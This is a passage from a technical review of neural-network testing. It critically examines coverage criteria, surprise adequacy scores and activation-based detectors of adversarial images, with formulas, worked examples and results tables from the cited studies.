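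Sign-sign coverage, which counts pairs of neurons, took too long to compute for the main study, so the researchers tested it separately on 200 sets of 1,000 images, with one CIFAR-10 network and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sets with more adversarial inputs tended to cover fewer pairs (correlation −0.54). This single result is evidence against the idea that a high sign-sign score means a better chance of exposing adversarial inputs.

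Failures on clean pictures matter too, so Chen and colleagues also drew sets of clean pictures and correlated coverage with the share that the network got wrong. Of 61 correlations, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. The ResNet-20 had 91.45% accuracy, so a random set of 1,000 pictures typically contains about 86 mistakes, give or take nine. Sets that vary so little would be hard to rank even with a useful criterion, so these results are weaker evidence against coverage than they seem. The sets with adversarial inputs varied over the whole range, so this problem does not affect them.

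### When the tests come from one class

The same team (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in a later version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. They compared sets that contained every class with sets drawn from only a tenth of the classes. They also kept the share of errors at 50% and varied the number of classes. All sets had 800 inputs. The table shows the correlations for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 and the Carlini–Wagner attack. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a tenth of them is a single class.

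| Criterion | With share of errors, ten classes | With share of errors, one class | With number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.03 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Top-k | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| k-multisection | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Neuron boundary | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.90 |
| Strong activation | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.88 |

Neuron coverage and top-k coverage track errors when all the images come from one class. In a set of only cat images, the clean ones activate the neurons that respond to cats, while an adversarial cat image that the network classifies as a truck also activates some "truck" neurons, so coverage rises. If the set also contains trucks, the truck images already activate those neurons, so the adversarial cat image doesn't raise coverage.

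Both criteria therefore seem to measure how many kinds of content the network detects. The correlations in the last column are less precise than they look, because the researchers calculated them from the median coverage at each of ten levels, which removes the variation between individual sets.

Yan and colleagues suggest using these criteria to generate tests from one class at a time. In a trial with 200 starting pictures of digits, a search guided by neuron coverage produced more errors when the pictures came from fewer classes. The trial did not include an unguided search for comparison, so it does not show whether coverage contributed to the result.

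The correlations are not stable. For a LeNet-5 trained on digits and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the correlation between k-multisection coverage and failures was 0.27 in the earlier version and −0.94 in the later one. Both versions used 1,000 sections per neuron, but they differed in the trained network, the code that computes coverage and how the sets were drawn. One or more of these differences reversed the sign.

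Both versions also tested surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise adequacy scores into sections and counts the sections that a test set reaches. In the later version, surprise coverage correlated positively with the share of errors in almost all cases, often above 0.9. But that version left out ImageNet, where the earlier version had found correlations close to zero. When Chen and colleagues lowered the upper limit of the range to exclude the top tenth of scores, the correlation for one form of surprise coverage on ResNet-20 fell from 0.68 to −0.86.

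### Coverage and retraining

A test set that exposes few failures could still be useful as training data. Training on DeepXplore's tests improved digit classifiers slightly more than training on random or adversarial inputs did, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage, because DeepXplore's search also optimizes for other goals.

Later results were mostly negative. Yan and colleagues describe a study in which higher coverage did not consistently lead to better networks after retraining, and a follow-up that confirmed this. They also cite a study that found only a very limited correlation between coverage and robustness. A fair test of coverage would retrain two copies of a network on the same number of adversarial inputs from the same attack, one on inputs chosen for high coverage and the other on inputs chosen at random. Without the random inputs for comparison, any gain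 in robustness could come from training on adversarial inputs rather than from higher coverage.

### A criterion based on covariance

Yuan and colleagues accepted much of this criticism and blamed it on treating neurons separately. Their criterion, NLC, measures how the activations of a whole layer vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

NLC_l = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j over the test set. It is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When i = j, it is the neuron's variance. The score for the network is the sum over all layers.

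Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage criteria measure variety by comparing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with 10,000 noisy copies made from 100 of them. They measured how much coverage each set added to that of the training pictures. For a ResNet-50, k-multisection coverage with ten sections rose by 8.9 points with the test set and by 40.0 points with the noisy copies. NLC rose more with the test set (1.03) than with the copies (0.05).

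NLC also rose more with successful adversarial inputs than with clean pictures. On the same network, the clean test set raised it by 1.0, Carlini–Wagner inputs by 2.4 and PGD inputs by 22.9. The 1,000 perturbed pictures that kept their labels raised it by no more than 0.2.

Their other experiment used the criteria to guide a search. The software changed the contrast, position, angle, texture or sharpness of a picture and kept the result if coverage rose. The table shows how many of the kept pictures a ResNet-50 mislabelled.

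| Guidance | CIFAR-10: mislabelled / kept | ImageNet: mislabelled / kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Strong activation | 5 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

This is the best evidence that a coverage criterion can help find failures. The comparison with unguided search is not quite fair, because the guided searches discarded pictures that had changed too much and the unguided search did not. On ImageNet, the search guided by the top-k pattern score is a better baseline. Nearly every ImageNet picture has its own pattern, so that search kept almost any picture within the limits on change. It had 72% of its pictures mislabelled, compared with almost 100% for the search guided by NLC.

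A picture passed the check if fewer than 20% of its pixels had changed, or if no value had changed by 102 or more brightness steps. Many of the changes would be obvious to a person, so the mislabelled pictures are not adversarial inputs in the usual sense. The experiment therefore shows that NLC can guide a search for errors under visible changes, but it provides little evidence about robustness within a limit such as 8/255.

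### The 2026 review of NLC

Kim and colleagues call the search experiment properly designed, but object to using NLC to measure the quality of a test set. Their main complaint is that the score either falls when useful tests are added or depends on the order of the tests. In the earlier example with activations of 10 and −10, the final variance is 62.5 if the milder tests come first and 100 if they come last.

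The reviewers shuffled each test set 20 times to measure how much input order affects the score. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences this large would not erase the large gap between clean and PGD inputs, but could reverse the ranking of two similar test sets.

They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score in every network. This layer appears to output the class scores, or logits, because Yuan and colleagues count exactly 990 more neurons in the ImageNet version of each network than in the CIFAR-10 version, which is the difference between 1,000 classes and 10. If so, NLC mostly measures how widely the logits vary, which a tester could measure without looking at hidden neurons. This would also explain why PGD, which can push the logits far past the boundary, raises the score so much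 more than Carlini–Wagner does.

Summing the covariances can also lower the NLC score when tests add new combinations of activations. Suppose two tests give a pair of neurons the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the layer's score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding tests with activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1) completes the set of combinations but reduces the covariance to 0 and the score to 0.5. NLC, like neuron counting, would therefore not count this kind of new combination as added coverage.

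Kim and colleagues propose replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill. In the example, the determinant rises from 0 to 1 when the new combinations are added. It can be hard to use in practice, because it is zero whenever one neuron in the layer never changes or the set has no more pictures than the layer has neurons. Like NLC, it can fall as tests are added.

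More broadly, the review objects to the assumption that a test set that exposes more failures should have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a rare fault may run very little of the code, while a large set of routine tests can run most of it without finding any faults. Similarly, a set containing only adversarial inputs can expose many failures and still leave much of a network's normal behaviour untested.

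Kim and colleagues also questioned Yuan and colleagues' assumption that perturbed pictures that keep their labels are weak tests. They made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by inserting typical developer mistakes. The clean test set detected 44 of the faults and the perturbed pictures detected 46. This difference is too small to show that the perturbed pictures are better tests, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

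### Measuring diversity instead

Several criteria partly track the variety of the test pictures, so a tester could try to measure variety directly, for example by comparing the pictures' pixels, the codes that an autoencoder gives them, or how well they compress together. The results can disagree, because two pictures that look the same to a person may produce very different activations.

Kim and colleagues show that the choice of pictures to copy matters a great deal. They grouped the CIFAR-10 test pictures by their activations, chose one from the centre of each of 100 groups, and made a full-sized set of noisy copies. The average distribution of activations in this set differed from that of the whole test set by 0.00008, on a scale where 0 means identical. When the 100 pictures all came from a single group, the difference was 0.011, more than 100 times as large. Noisy copies of a few pictures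 can therefore look almost as varied as the full test set, although Yuan and colleagues had treated such copies as lacking variety by design.

A set scores higher on this measure when it resembles the original test pictures, which doesn't mean it is varied. A set of unusual pictures would score badly, though it might expose more failures. Another measure groups pictures by their main features and counts the groups that a set reaches. On that measure, 40 pictures matched the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000, but a developer would be unlikely to replace the full set with those 40 on that basis.

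Input distribution coverage, introduced in 2023, uses an autoencoder to reduce each image to a few features, then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. It needs no access to the classifier's neurons. Kim and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly with fault detection and complements criteria based on activations.

### What coverage can still be used for

Developers can use neuron coverage and top-k coverage to detect that a test set lacks whole kinds of content. If the pictures have labels, counting the labels also reveals missing classes and takes almost no computation. The scores would be more useful for unlabelled pictures, or for finding gaps within a class, such as when all the cats were photographed indoors. Yan and colleagues did not test the second use, because they measured variety only by the number of classes.

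A criterion can also guide a search for new tests, as NLC did, if developers judge the search by the errors it finds and compare it with an unguided search under the same limits. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, so that one layer's coverage does not obscure that of the others. They also suggest using real or deliberately inserted faults to evaluate criteria on a series of test sets, each containing the previous one.

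A coverage score cannot replace an attack as a test of robustness to adversarial inputs. Robust accuracy depends on how the network labels perturbed images, but the same network can score high or low on coverage depending on which images the developer tests.

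## Surprise adequacy: comparing an input with the training data

Counting criteria are poorly suited to judging a single picture because their scores barely respond to its activations. Under k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron, a picture whose activations all lie within their training ranges reaches one section of each neuron and scores 0.1%. A picture that pushes some neurons outside their ranges scores even less, because it reaches no section of those neurons. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, used this criterion to argue that counting is too coarse to capture subtle differences in behaviour. Their alternative, surprise adequacy, treats activations as continuous numbers and measures how far one picture's activation trace departs from those of the training pictures.

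They expected a network to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They thought a good test set should range from pictures much like the training data to pictures very unlike it but still relevant to the task. For a classifier, they compare a picture only with training pictures to which the network gives the same label. If the network labels an adversarial picture of a cat "truck", the score therefore measures how unusual the picture's trace is for a truck.

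### Three ways to measure surprise

Write α(x) for the activation trace of picture x, and T_c for the training pictures that share its predicted label c. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, or LSA, estimates how densely the training traces crowd around α(x). It places a bell curve K on each training trace and averages the heights of these curves at α(x):

f(x) = (1/|T_c|) · Σ K( α(x) − α(xᵢ) ), summed over all xᵢ in T_c

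LSA(x) = −log f(x)

The logarithm turns a low density into a high score. An earlier detector of adversarial inputs used the same kind of density estimate.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training pictures have traces (1, 1) and (2, 1) for class A and (6, 1) and (7, 2) for class B. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a picture that the network labels A has an LSA of 1.96 when its trace is (1.5, 1), midway between the two class A traces. The LSA is 4.06 for a trace of (2, 3) and 5.61 for (4.5, 1). These scores don't depend on class B's traces.

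Distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, does use the other classes. It finds the nearest training trace with the same predicted label, x_a, and then the trace of any other class that is nearest to x_a, which is x_b. The score is the ratio of two distances:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖ / ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖

For the picture at (2, 3), the nearest class A trace is (2, 1), at a distance of 2. The class B trace nearest to (2, 1) is (6, 1), at a distance of 4, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The picture at (4.5, 1) has the same two reference points and scores 2.5/4 = 0.625.

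The third version, MDSA, appeared in 2020. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a group, allowing for how much the group varies in each direction. With μ as the average training trace and C as the covariance matrix of those traces,

MDSA(x) = √( (α(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α(x) − μ) )

If two neurons vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a trace that differs from the average by 2 units along the first neuron scores 1, while a trace that differs by 2 units along the second scores 4. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) print the formula with the covariance matrix C instead of its inverse, which would swap these two scores. This must be a mistake, because their estimate of the computation required includes inverting the matrix.

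MDSA is the fastest of the three on a new image because, once μ and C⁻¹ are calculated, it no longer needs the individual training traces, whereas LSA and DSA compare each new image with all of them.

### Closeness to a class boundary

Kim and colleagues designed DSA to give high scores to inputs near the boundary between classes in activation space. The score works as intended on the straight line from (2, 1) to (6, 1). The halfway point (4, 1) scores 0.5, and (4.5, 1) scores higher because it is closer to class B. The network can still label that point A, since its decision boundary does not have to lie halfway between the training traces.

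Away from that line, the approximation fails. The picture at (2, 3) also scores 0.5, but it has moved sideways and is 4.47 units from the nearest class B trace, farther than (2, 1) is. A picture at (−2, 1), on the far side of class A, scores 3/5 = 0.6 although it is 8 units from class B. A high DSA can therefore mean that a trace is close to another class, or only that it is far from its own.

A successful attack can also produce a low score. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of class A until the network labels it B and its trace is (6.2, 1). The nearest trace with the predicted label is now (6, 1), so the score is only 0.2/4 = 0.05.

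### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage turns the scores into a coverage criterion for a set of pictures X. The tester divides the range of scores from a lower limit L to an upper limit U into n equal sections and calculates

SC(X) = (number of sections that contain the score of at least one picture in X) / n

With four sections between 0 and 1, the DSA scores of 0.5 and 0.625 fall into the second and third, so coverage is 50%. Each picture can cover only one section, so 100 pictures can cover at most 10% of 1,000 sections.

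The scores have no natural maximum, so the tester has to choose the upper limit, U. A photograph of a traffic sign might have an extremely high surprise score for an animal classifier, but it would be a useless test.

The tester also has to choose a layer, and different set-ups can give very different results. Kim and colleagues measured how much surprise coverage rose when they added inputs from five attacks to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. In the 2018 version of their study, coverage based on LSA rose from 46.2% to 63.2%, and the inputs from BIM-B contributed 1.9 points. In the 2023 version, it rose from 34.3% to 80.0%, and BIM-B contributed 39.1 points. Between the two versions, they retrained the network, moved from the third activation layer to the sixth and changed the limits.

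Because the scores rose together, they concluded that surprise coverage correlates with the counting criteria other than neuron coverage. This is weak evidence, since none of these scores can fall when a tester adds pictures.

### Detecting five attacks

To test surprise adequacy as a detector, Kim and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial inputs with each attack. They fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial pictures, then tested it on the remaining 18,000. The regression takes a single score as input and learns whether high or low scores indicate an attack and how sharply to separate them. Each detector was therefore trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on.

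The table gives the ROC-AUC in per cent for the first activation layer and the last hidden layer of each network.

| Pictures, score and layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LSA, first | 100.00 | 99.94 | 100.00 | 98.17 | 99.48 |
| MNIST, LSA, last | 93.29 | 81.70 | 86.73 | 94.45 | 37.96 |
| MNIST, DSA, first | 100.00 | 99.85 | 100.00 | 97.79 | 99.39 |
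| MNIST, DSA, last | 98.45 | 99.43 | 97.40 | 97.07 | 99.10 |
| CIFAR-10, LSA, first | 72.91 | 61.59 | 63.30 | 76.85 | 74.01 |
| CIFAR-10, LSA, last | 59.28 | 52.66 | 99.60 | 73.26 | 62.15 |
| CIFAR-10, DSA, first | 65.00 | 62.25 | 61.57 | 73.85 | 79.09 |
| CIFAR-10, DSA, last | 70.35 | 70.65 | 90.47 | 90.46 | 94.53 |

DSA worked well in every layer on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the best layer depended on the attack. LSA detected FGSM best just after the first pooling step, with a ROC-AUC of 93.31%, but it detected BIM-B best near the end of the network. For BIM-A, neither LSA nor DSA exceeded a ROC-AUC of 71.44% in any layer. Calculating DSA from all neurons together did not remove the need to choose a layer, as its ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 71.66% to 92.84%.

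In the 2023 version, which covered four networks and all three scores, the last hidden layer gave the best result in only 17 of 57 combinations, although researchers had often assumed that this layer holds the most useful information for detection. A developer who does not know which attack to expect has no general rule for choosing a layer.

### When adversarial inputs look normal

The lowest value in the table, 37.96%, is well below chance. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, Carlini–Wagner inputs mostly had lower LSA than clean test digits. The network misclassified these inputs, yet their traces looked more typical of the wrong class than many clean digits' traces did of the right one. A detector that flags high surprise would miss most of them and flag clean digits.

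DSA reached 99.10% on the same attack in the same layer. One possible reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack can stop close to the decision boundary, where the nearest training traces have neighbours of another class. These neighbours make DSA's denominator small and its score high, whereas LSA ignores other classes.

The 2023 paper repeats the figure of 37.96%, but its new measurements suggest that a minor setting, the number of neurons dropped, can change the result. LSA usually drops neurons whose activations hardly vary, because they can make the density calculation fail. For Carlini–Wagner inputs, the ROC-AUC was 68.88% with all 128 neurons of the layer, 33.64% without the eight least variable, and 64.45% without the 17 least variable.

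Eight nearly constant neurons are unlikely to affect the density this much. Reversing the detector's rule would turn 33.64% into 66.36%, close to the other two values. The scores may therefore be about equally informative in all three cases, and the logistic regression may have learned to flag high scores in one case and low scores in the others.

If so, a ROC-AUC above 50% does not prove that adversarial inputs were more surprising than clean ones. But for most attacks, the 2018 paper's plots of individual scores show higher surprise for adversarial inputs.

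### The retraining experiment

Kim and colleagues also asked whether surprise can help developers choose adversarial inputs for further training. They defined four overlapping ranges of scores: the lowest quarter of the range up to U, the lower half, the lower three quarters and the full range. From each, they drew 100 adversarial inputs at random, trained the network on them for five more passes and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial inputs from the same attack. They repeated this 20 times.

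The improvement of up to 77.5% reported in the paper's abstract is a relative increase, measured on the MNIST network with FGSM inputs and DSA. In the results table, average accuracy was 15.60% after training on inputs from the lowest quarter of the DSA range and 27.69% after training on inputs from the full range. This is a gain of 12.1 percentage points, and the better network still mislabelled 72% of the inputs. The running text gives the second accuracy as 28.69%, which is evidently a misprint because it would make the increase 84%.

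The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations. But drawing at random from the full range is almost the same as ignoring surprise, since it leaves out only inputs with scores above U. The experiment suggests that training only on unsurprising inputs can give worse results, but it does not show that selecting by surprise is better than selecting at random.

One comparison suggests that something besides the selection of inputs affected the 2018 results. For Carlini–Wagner inputs on MNIST, sampling from the full range of LSA gave an accuracy of 92.56%, while sampling from the full range of DSA gave 13.61%. Unless the upper limits excluded many inputs, both samples were nearly random draws from the same set, so the accuracies should have been similar. In the 2023 rerun, they were 15.17% for LSA and 15.63% for DSA.

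The main result was also smaller in the rerun. With FGSM and DSA, accuracy was 24.57% after retraining on inputs from the lowest quarter of scores and 28.86% after retraining on inputs from the full range, a difference of 4.3 points. The full range was best in 39 of 66 configurations, usually by a small margin. Kim and colleagues then wrote that surprise adequacy alone is probably not enough to guide retraining. A high score indicates that the training data lacked similar pictures, but adding other missing pictures might improve the network more.

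All these accuracies were measured on adversarial inputs built against the network before retraining. An attack on the retrained network could find others, so the results provide little evidence about its robust accuracy.

### Replication and larger datasets

In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) repeated part of the detection experiment with 100 separately trained MNIST networks of the same design. Against FGSM, the average ROC-AUC was 97.1% for DSA and 92.4% for LSA. Against digits with realistic corruptions, such as altered contrast, the averages were 83.5% for DSA and 77.9% for LSA. These results support the original finding for simple images and a one-step attack.

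The replication also showed that the result depends on the training run. Against FGSM, the ROC-AUC of LSA ranged from 88.2% to 96.3% across the 100 networks, which differed only in the randomness of training. The ROC-AUC of DSA varied much less, by 2.3 points. Weiss and colleagues recommend calculating LSA on several separately trained networks.

They also sped up the calculations by rewriting the software to handle many pictures at once and to obtain the label and the activations in a single pass through the network. On a desktop computer, the time to calculate DSA for 10,000 test digits fell from 132 seconds to 4. LSA took 4 seconds instead of 10 on a laptop but was no faster on the desktop. Comparing each picture with only a random third of the training traces lowered DSA's ROC-AUC against FGSM by less than one point.

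In 2023, Kim and colleagues extended their study to SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On SVHN, the ROC-AUC of DSA ranged from 81% for BIM-A to 100% for BIM-B. On CIFAR-100, it was 53% for BIM-A, 60% for BIM-B, 64% for FGSM and 86% for Carlini–Wagner, so DSA clearly separated only the Carlini–Wagner inputs from clean pictures.

The team used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures, to test computing time. LSA and MDSA each took more than four hours, which shows that the calculation is feasible at this scale. Using a tenth of the training pictures reduced the time for MDSA to about 27 minutes, but the resulting ranking of the test pictures had a correlation of only 0.75 with the ranking from the full training set. With three tenths, the correlation was 0.96. Pictures with higher scores were harder to classify correctly, but the team did not test any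 adversarial inputs on ImageNet, so the study does not show that the scores detect attacks at this scale.

The three scores can give different results. On CIFAR-10, LSA and MDSA ranked pictures similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation between LSA and DSA was only 0.10. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it is the fastest. On their CIFAR-10 network, using MDSA instead of DSA would have reduced the ROC-AUC for Carlini–Wagner inputs from 80% to 49%.

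### Later criticism and use

Kim and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of surprise adequacy, say in their 2026 review of NLC that the surprise score is not a coverage criterion because it has no upper limit. Only dividing its range into sections gives testers a finite set of targets. Kim and colleagues also criticise coverage studies for concentrating on adversarial inputs and rarely testing other faults, such as mistakes in a developer's code. LidSA, a later variant of surprise adequacy, uses only the neurons that matter most to the network's output and estimates how many dimensions the traces around a picture occupy.

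The original scores are still used. *MetaSel*, a 2025 method for choosing tests for fine-tuned networks, includes all three in its experiments. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) puts LSA and DSA into a software package with other test criteria, partly because developers in industry had found such tools hard to run. Users can set the layer and the variance threshold or accept the defaults, but the earlier results show that these two settings can change the scores considerably.

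### Error, unfamiliarity or the mark of an attack

If surprise measured error, it should pick out the classifier's mistakes among ordinary pictures. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, ranked test pictures by various scores and calculated how early a tester working down each list would find the misclassified ones. A random order gives a result of about 50%, and a higher result means the mistakes come earlier.

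They compared surprise with DeepGini, a score calculated only from the network's class probabilities. It equals 1 minus the sum of their squares, so probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% give 0.43, and complete certainty gives 0. The table shows the results for clean test pictures, averaged over 100 networks for each collection.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Time for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 92.48% | 61.17% | 1,143 seconds |
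| LSA | 87.47% | 49.77% | 135 seconds |
| MDSA | 89.86% | 56.13% | 128 seconds |
| DeepGini | 98.22% | 70.89% | 3 seconds |

On CIFAR-10, ranking images by LSA was no better than a random order at finding mistakes. Ranking them by highest class probability, the simplest confidence score, worked as well as DeepGini and predicted errors better than any comparison with the training traces.

Weiss and Tonella left out adversarial inputs because many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class scores highest, which leaves the network with low confidence and gives confidence scores an unfair advantage. They used corrupted images instead, and DeepGini still came out ahead on all the image datasets, though only narrowly on pictures of clothing.

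Ambiguous pictures provide a sharper test, because a network's prediction can be uncertain even when a picture closely resembles the training data. For *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) generated digits that a person could reasonably read in two ways, such as a shape between a 3 and an 8. They included some in the training data so that new ones would resemble it but still produce uncertain predictions. They then measured how well each score separated ordinary digits from four kinds of difficult input. "Invalid" pictures are items of clothing given to a digit classifier. The values are ROC-AUCs, and the last column gives the results of flagging pictures whose highest class probability is low.

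| Difficult input | DSA | LSA | MDSA | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 48% | 17% | 31% | 96% |
| Adversarial | 93% | 78% | 94% | 79% |
| Corrupted | 87% | 73% | 87% | 78% |
| Invalid | 98% | 77% | 98% | 79% |

DSA and MDSA detected the three unfamiliar kinds better than low confidence did, but none of the surprise scores detected ambiguity. This is partly because the training data made ambiguous digits familiar. That doesn't explain why LSA was so far below 50%, which means that ambiguous digits looked more normal than ordinary ones. The DSA result also counts against interpreting DSA as closeness to a class boundary, because digits between two classes should lie near such a boundary.

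These results are much more consistent with surprise measuring unfamiliarity than with it measuring error. An adversarial input is surprising only if the attack moves its trace away from the training traces in the chosen layer, so attacks can differ in how surprising their inputs are. The clearest comparison is between BIM-A, which stops when the label changes, and BIM-B, which continues. In the last hidden layer of the 2018 CIFAR-10 network, LSA detected BIM-B with a ROC-AUC of 99.60% and BIM-A with 52.66%. The extra steps that BIM-B takes after the label changes made the attack detectable.

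## Flagging adversarial inputs from activations at run time

A surprise score becomes a detector once someone decides how high is too high. Researchers have built detectors on many other scores as well, and most of them work in four steps:

1. The software runs a picture through the network and records the activations in chosen layers.
2. A formula or a small trained classifier turns the activation trace into one score.
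3. The software compares the score with a threshold.
4. It accepts the network's label if the score looks normal and flags the picture if not.

Developers normally set the threshold using clean pictures, because they cannot know which attacks will arrive. To aim for a false-positive rate of 5%, a developer can score 1,000 clean pictures that the network did not train on and put the threshold just below the 50th highest score. The actual rate will be close to 5% only if the clean pictures in use resemble those 1,000.

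Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from attacks that ignore the detector and try only to change the label.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean pictures. Fewer than one in 50 of its 5,090 alarms is real.

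In general, if a share p of all pictures is adversarial, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pT / ( pT + (1 − p)F )

The table keeps T at 95% and lowers F.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | about 195 | 49% |

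With a real detector, raising the threshold to lower F would also lower T, so the last row is harder to reach than it looks. It is also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of n clean test pictures, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To support a rate of 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 clean pictures with no alarms. Several of the experiments below used 200 or fewer clean pictures.

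### Density, dimensionality and distance

Three scores from 2017 and 2018 shaped most later work. Reuben Feinman and colleagues used the same kind of density estimate as likelihood-based surprise adequacy, again with the training traces of the predicted class c:

KD(x) = (1/|T_c|) · Σ exp( −‖α(x) − α(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over all xᵢ in T_c

A low density is suspicious, but how low it gets depends on the width σ. Suppose a class has two training traces, at distances 1 and 2 from a clean picture's trace, and an attack moves the trace to distances 3 and 4. The density falls by a factor of about 3,000 with σ = 1, but by less than half with σ = 4. As a second signal, Feinman and colleagues measured how much the network's answer varied over many runs, each with random neurons switched off.

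Xingjun Ma and colleagues used local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which estimates in how many directions the data spread out around a point. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^d, so in a high-dimensional region most neighbours are almost equally far away. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest traces, in increasing order,

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ / r_k ) ]

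Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The reasoning was that a perturbation pushes the trace out of the thin region that clean traces occupy and into the surrounding space, where the LID is higher. The detector calculates the LID at every layer and feeds the values to a logistic regression, which has to be trained on examples of attacks.

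Kimin Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance. They computed an average trace μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix C for all classes together, and took the distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (α(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α(x) − μ_c)

The surprise score MDSA uses the predicted class instead, and the two scores can differ widely. Suppose the average traces are (0, 0) for cats and (6, 0) for trucks, and both neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. An altered cat that the network labels "truck" has the trace (1, 0) in some hidden layer. Its squared distance is 25 from the truck average, which MDSA uses, but only 1 from the cat average, so M(x) is 1 and the picture looks normal in that layer. Lee and colleagues combined the distances from several layers because the change may be detectable in another one.

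A score of this kind adds very little computing time once the developer has stored the statistics for clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, timed a Mahalanobis detector on a CLIP-style model at 6.12 milliseconds per image. Reading the model's confidence took 5.88 milliseconds, so the detector added about 4%.

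### Graphs of how activations flow

A density or distance score treats a layer's activations as a point in space and doesn't account for how the previous layer produced them. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) also records how they were produced, using an inference provenance graph. Each activated neuron becomes a node that stores its activation, and each weight that connects two activated neurons becomes an edge. Different images activate different neurons, so their graphs differ.

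A graph neural network, in which every node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, classifies the graphs. It distinguished clean graphs from adversarial ones with 99% accuracy. The work mainly aimed to repair networks, and it does not report a false-positive rate for this result.

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) built a full detector on such graphs for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. To keep the graphs manageable, they used one node per filter and stored three summaries of the filter's activations: the average, the L2 norm and a measure of how many are inactive. Each image's graph has 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 edges.

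For each of six attacks, they trained a detector on 800 clean and 800 adversarial images and tested it on 200 of each. They also trained detectors on white-box attacks alone and tested them on black-box attacks, and vice versa. The table gives the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. APGD-DLR is AutoAttack's version of PGD with the logit-based loss, SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and SIT relies on transfer.

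| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained only on the other kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (white-box) | 91.0% | 100% |
| PGD (white-box) | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| APGD-DLR (white-box) | 89.0% | 100% |
| Square (black-box) | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| SIT (black-box) | 99.0% | 100% |

The detectors caught all three white-box attacks more often when they had not been trained on them, which is odd. The small size of the test may explain this. Every percentage in the last column is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the transfer test probably used only 30 clean and 30 adversarial pictures per attack. If so, a false-positive rate of 1% means no false alarms among 30 clean pictures, and the true rate could be almost 10%.

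The perturbations are a bigger problem because their budget went up to 0.3, about 76 of 255 brightness steps and more than nine times the usual 8/255. Changes that large can be easy to see. No experiment tested the detector on clean pictures with random noise of the same strength, so it may only have learned to recognise heavy noise. NeuroTrace also beat CIGA, an earlier graph detector, on every attack, by almost ten points on PGD, but NeuroTrace had trained on the attacks, while CIGA learns only from clean pictures.

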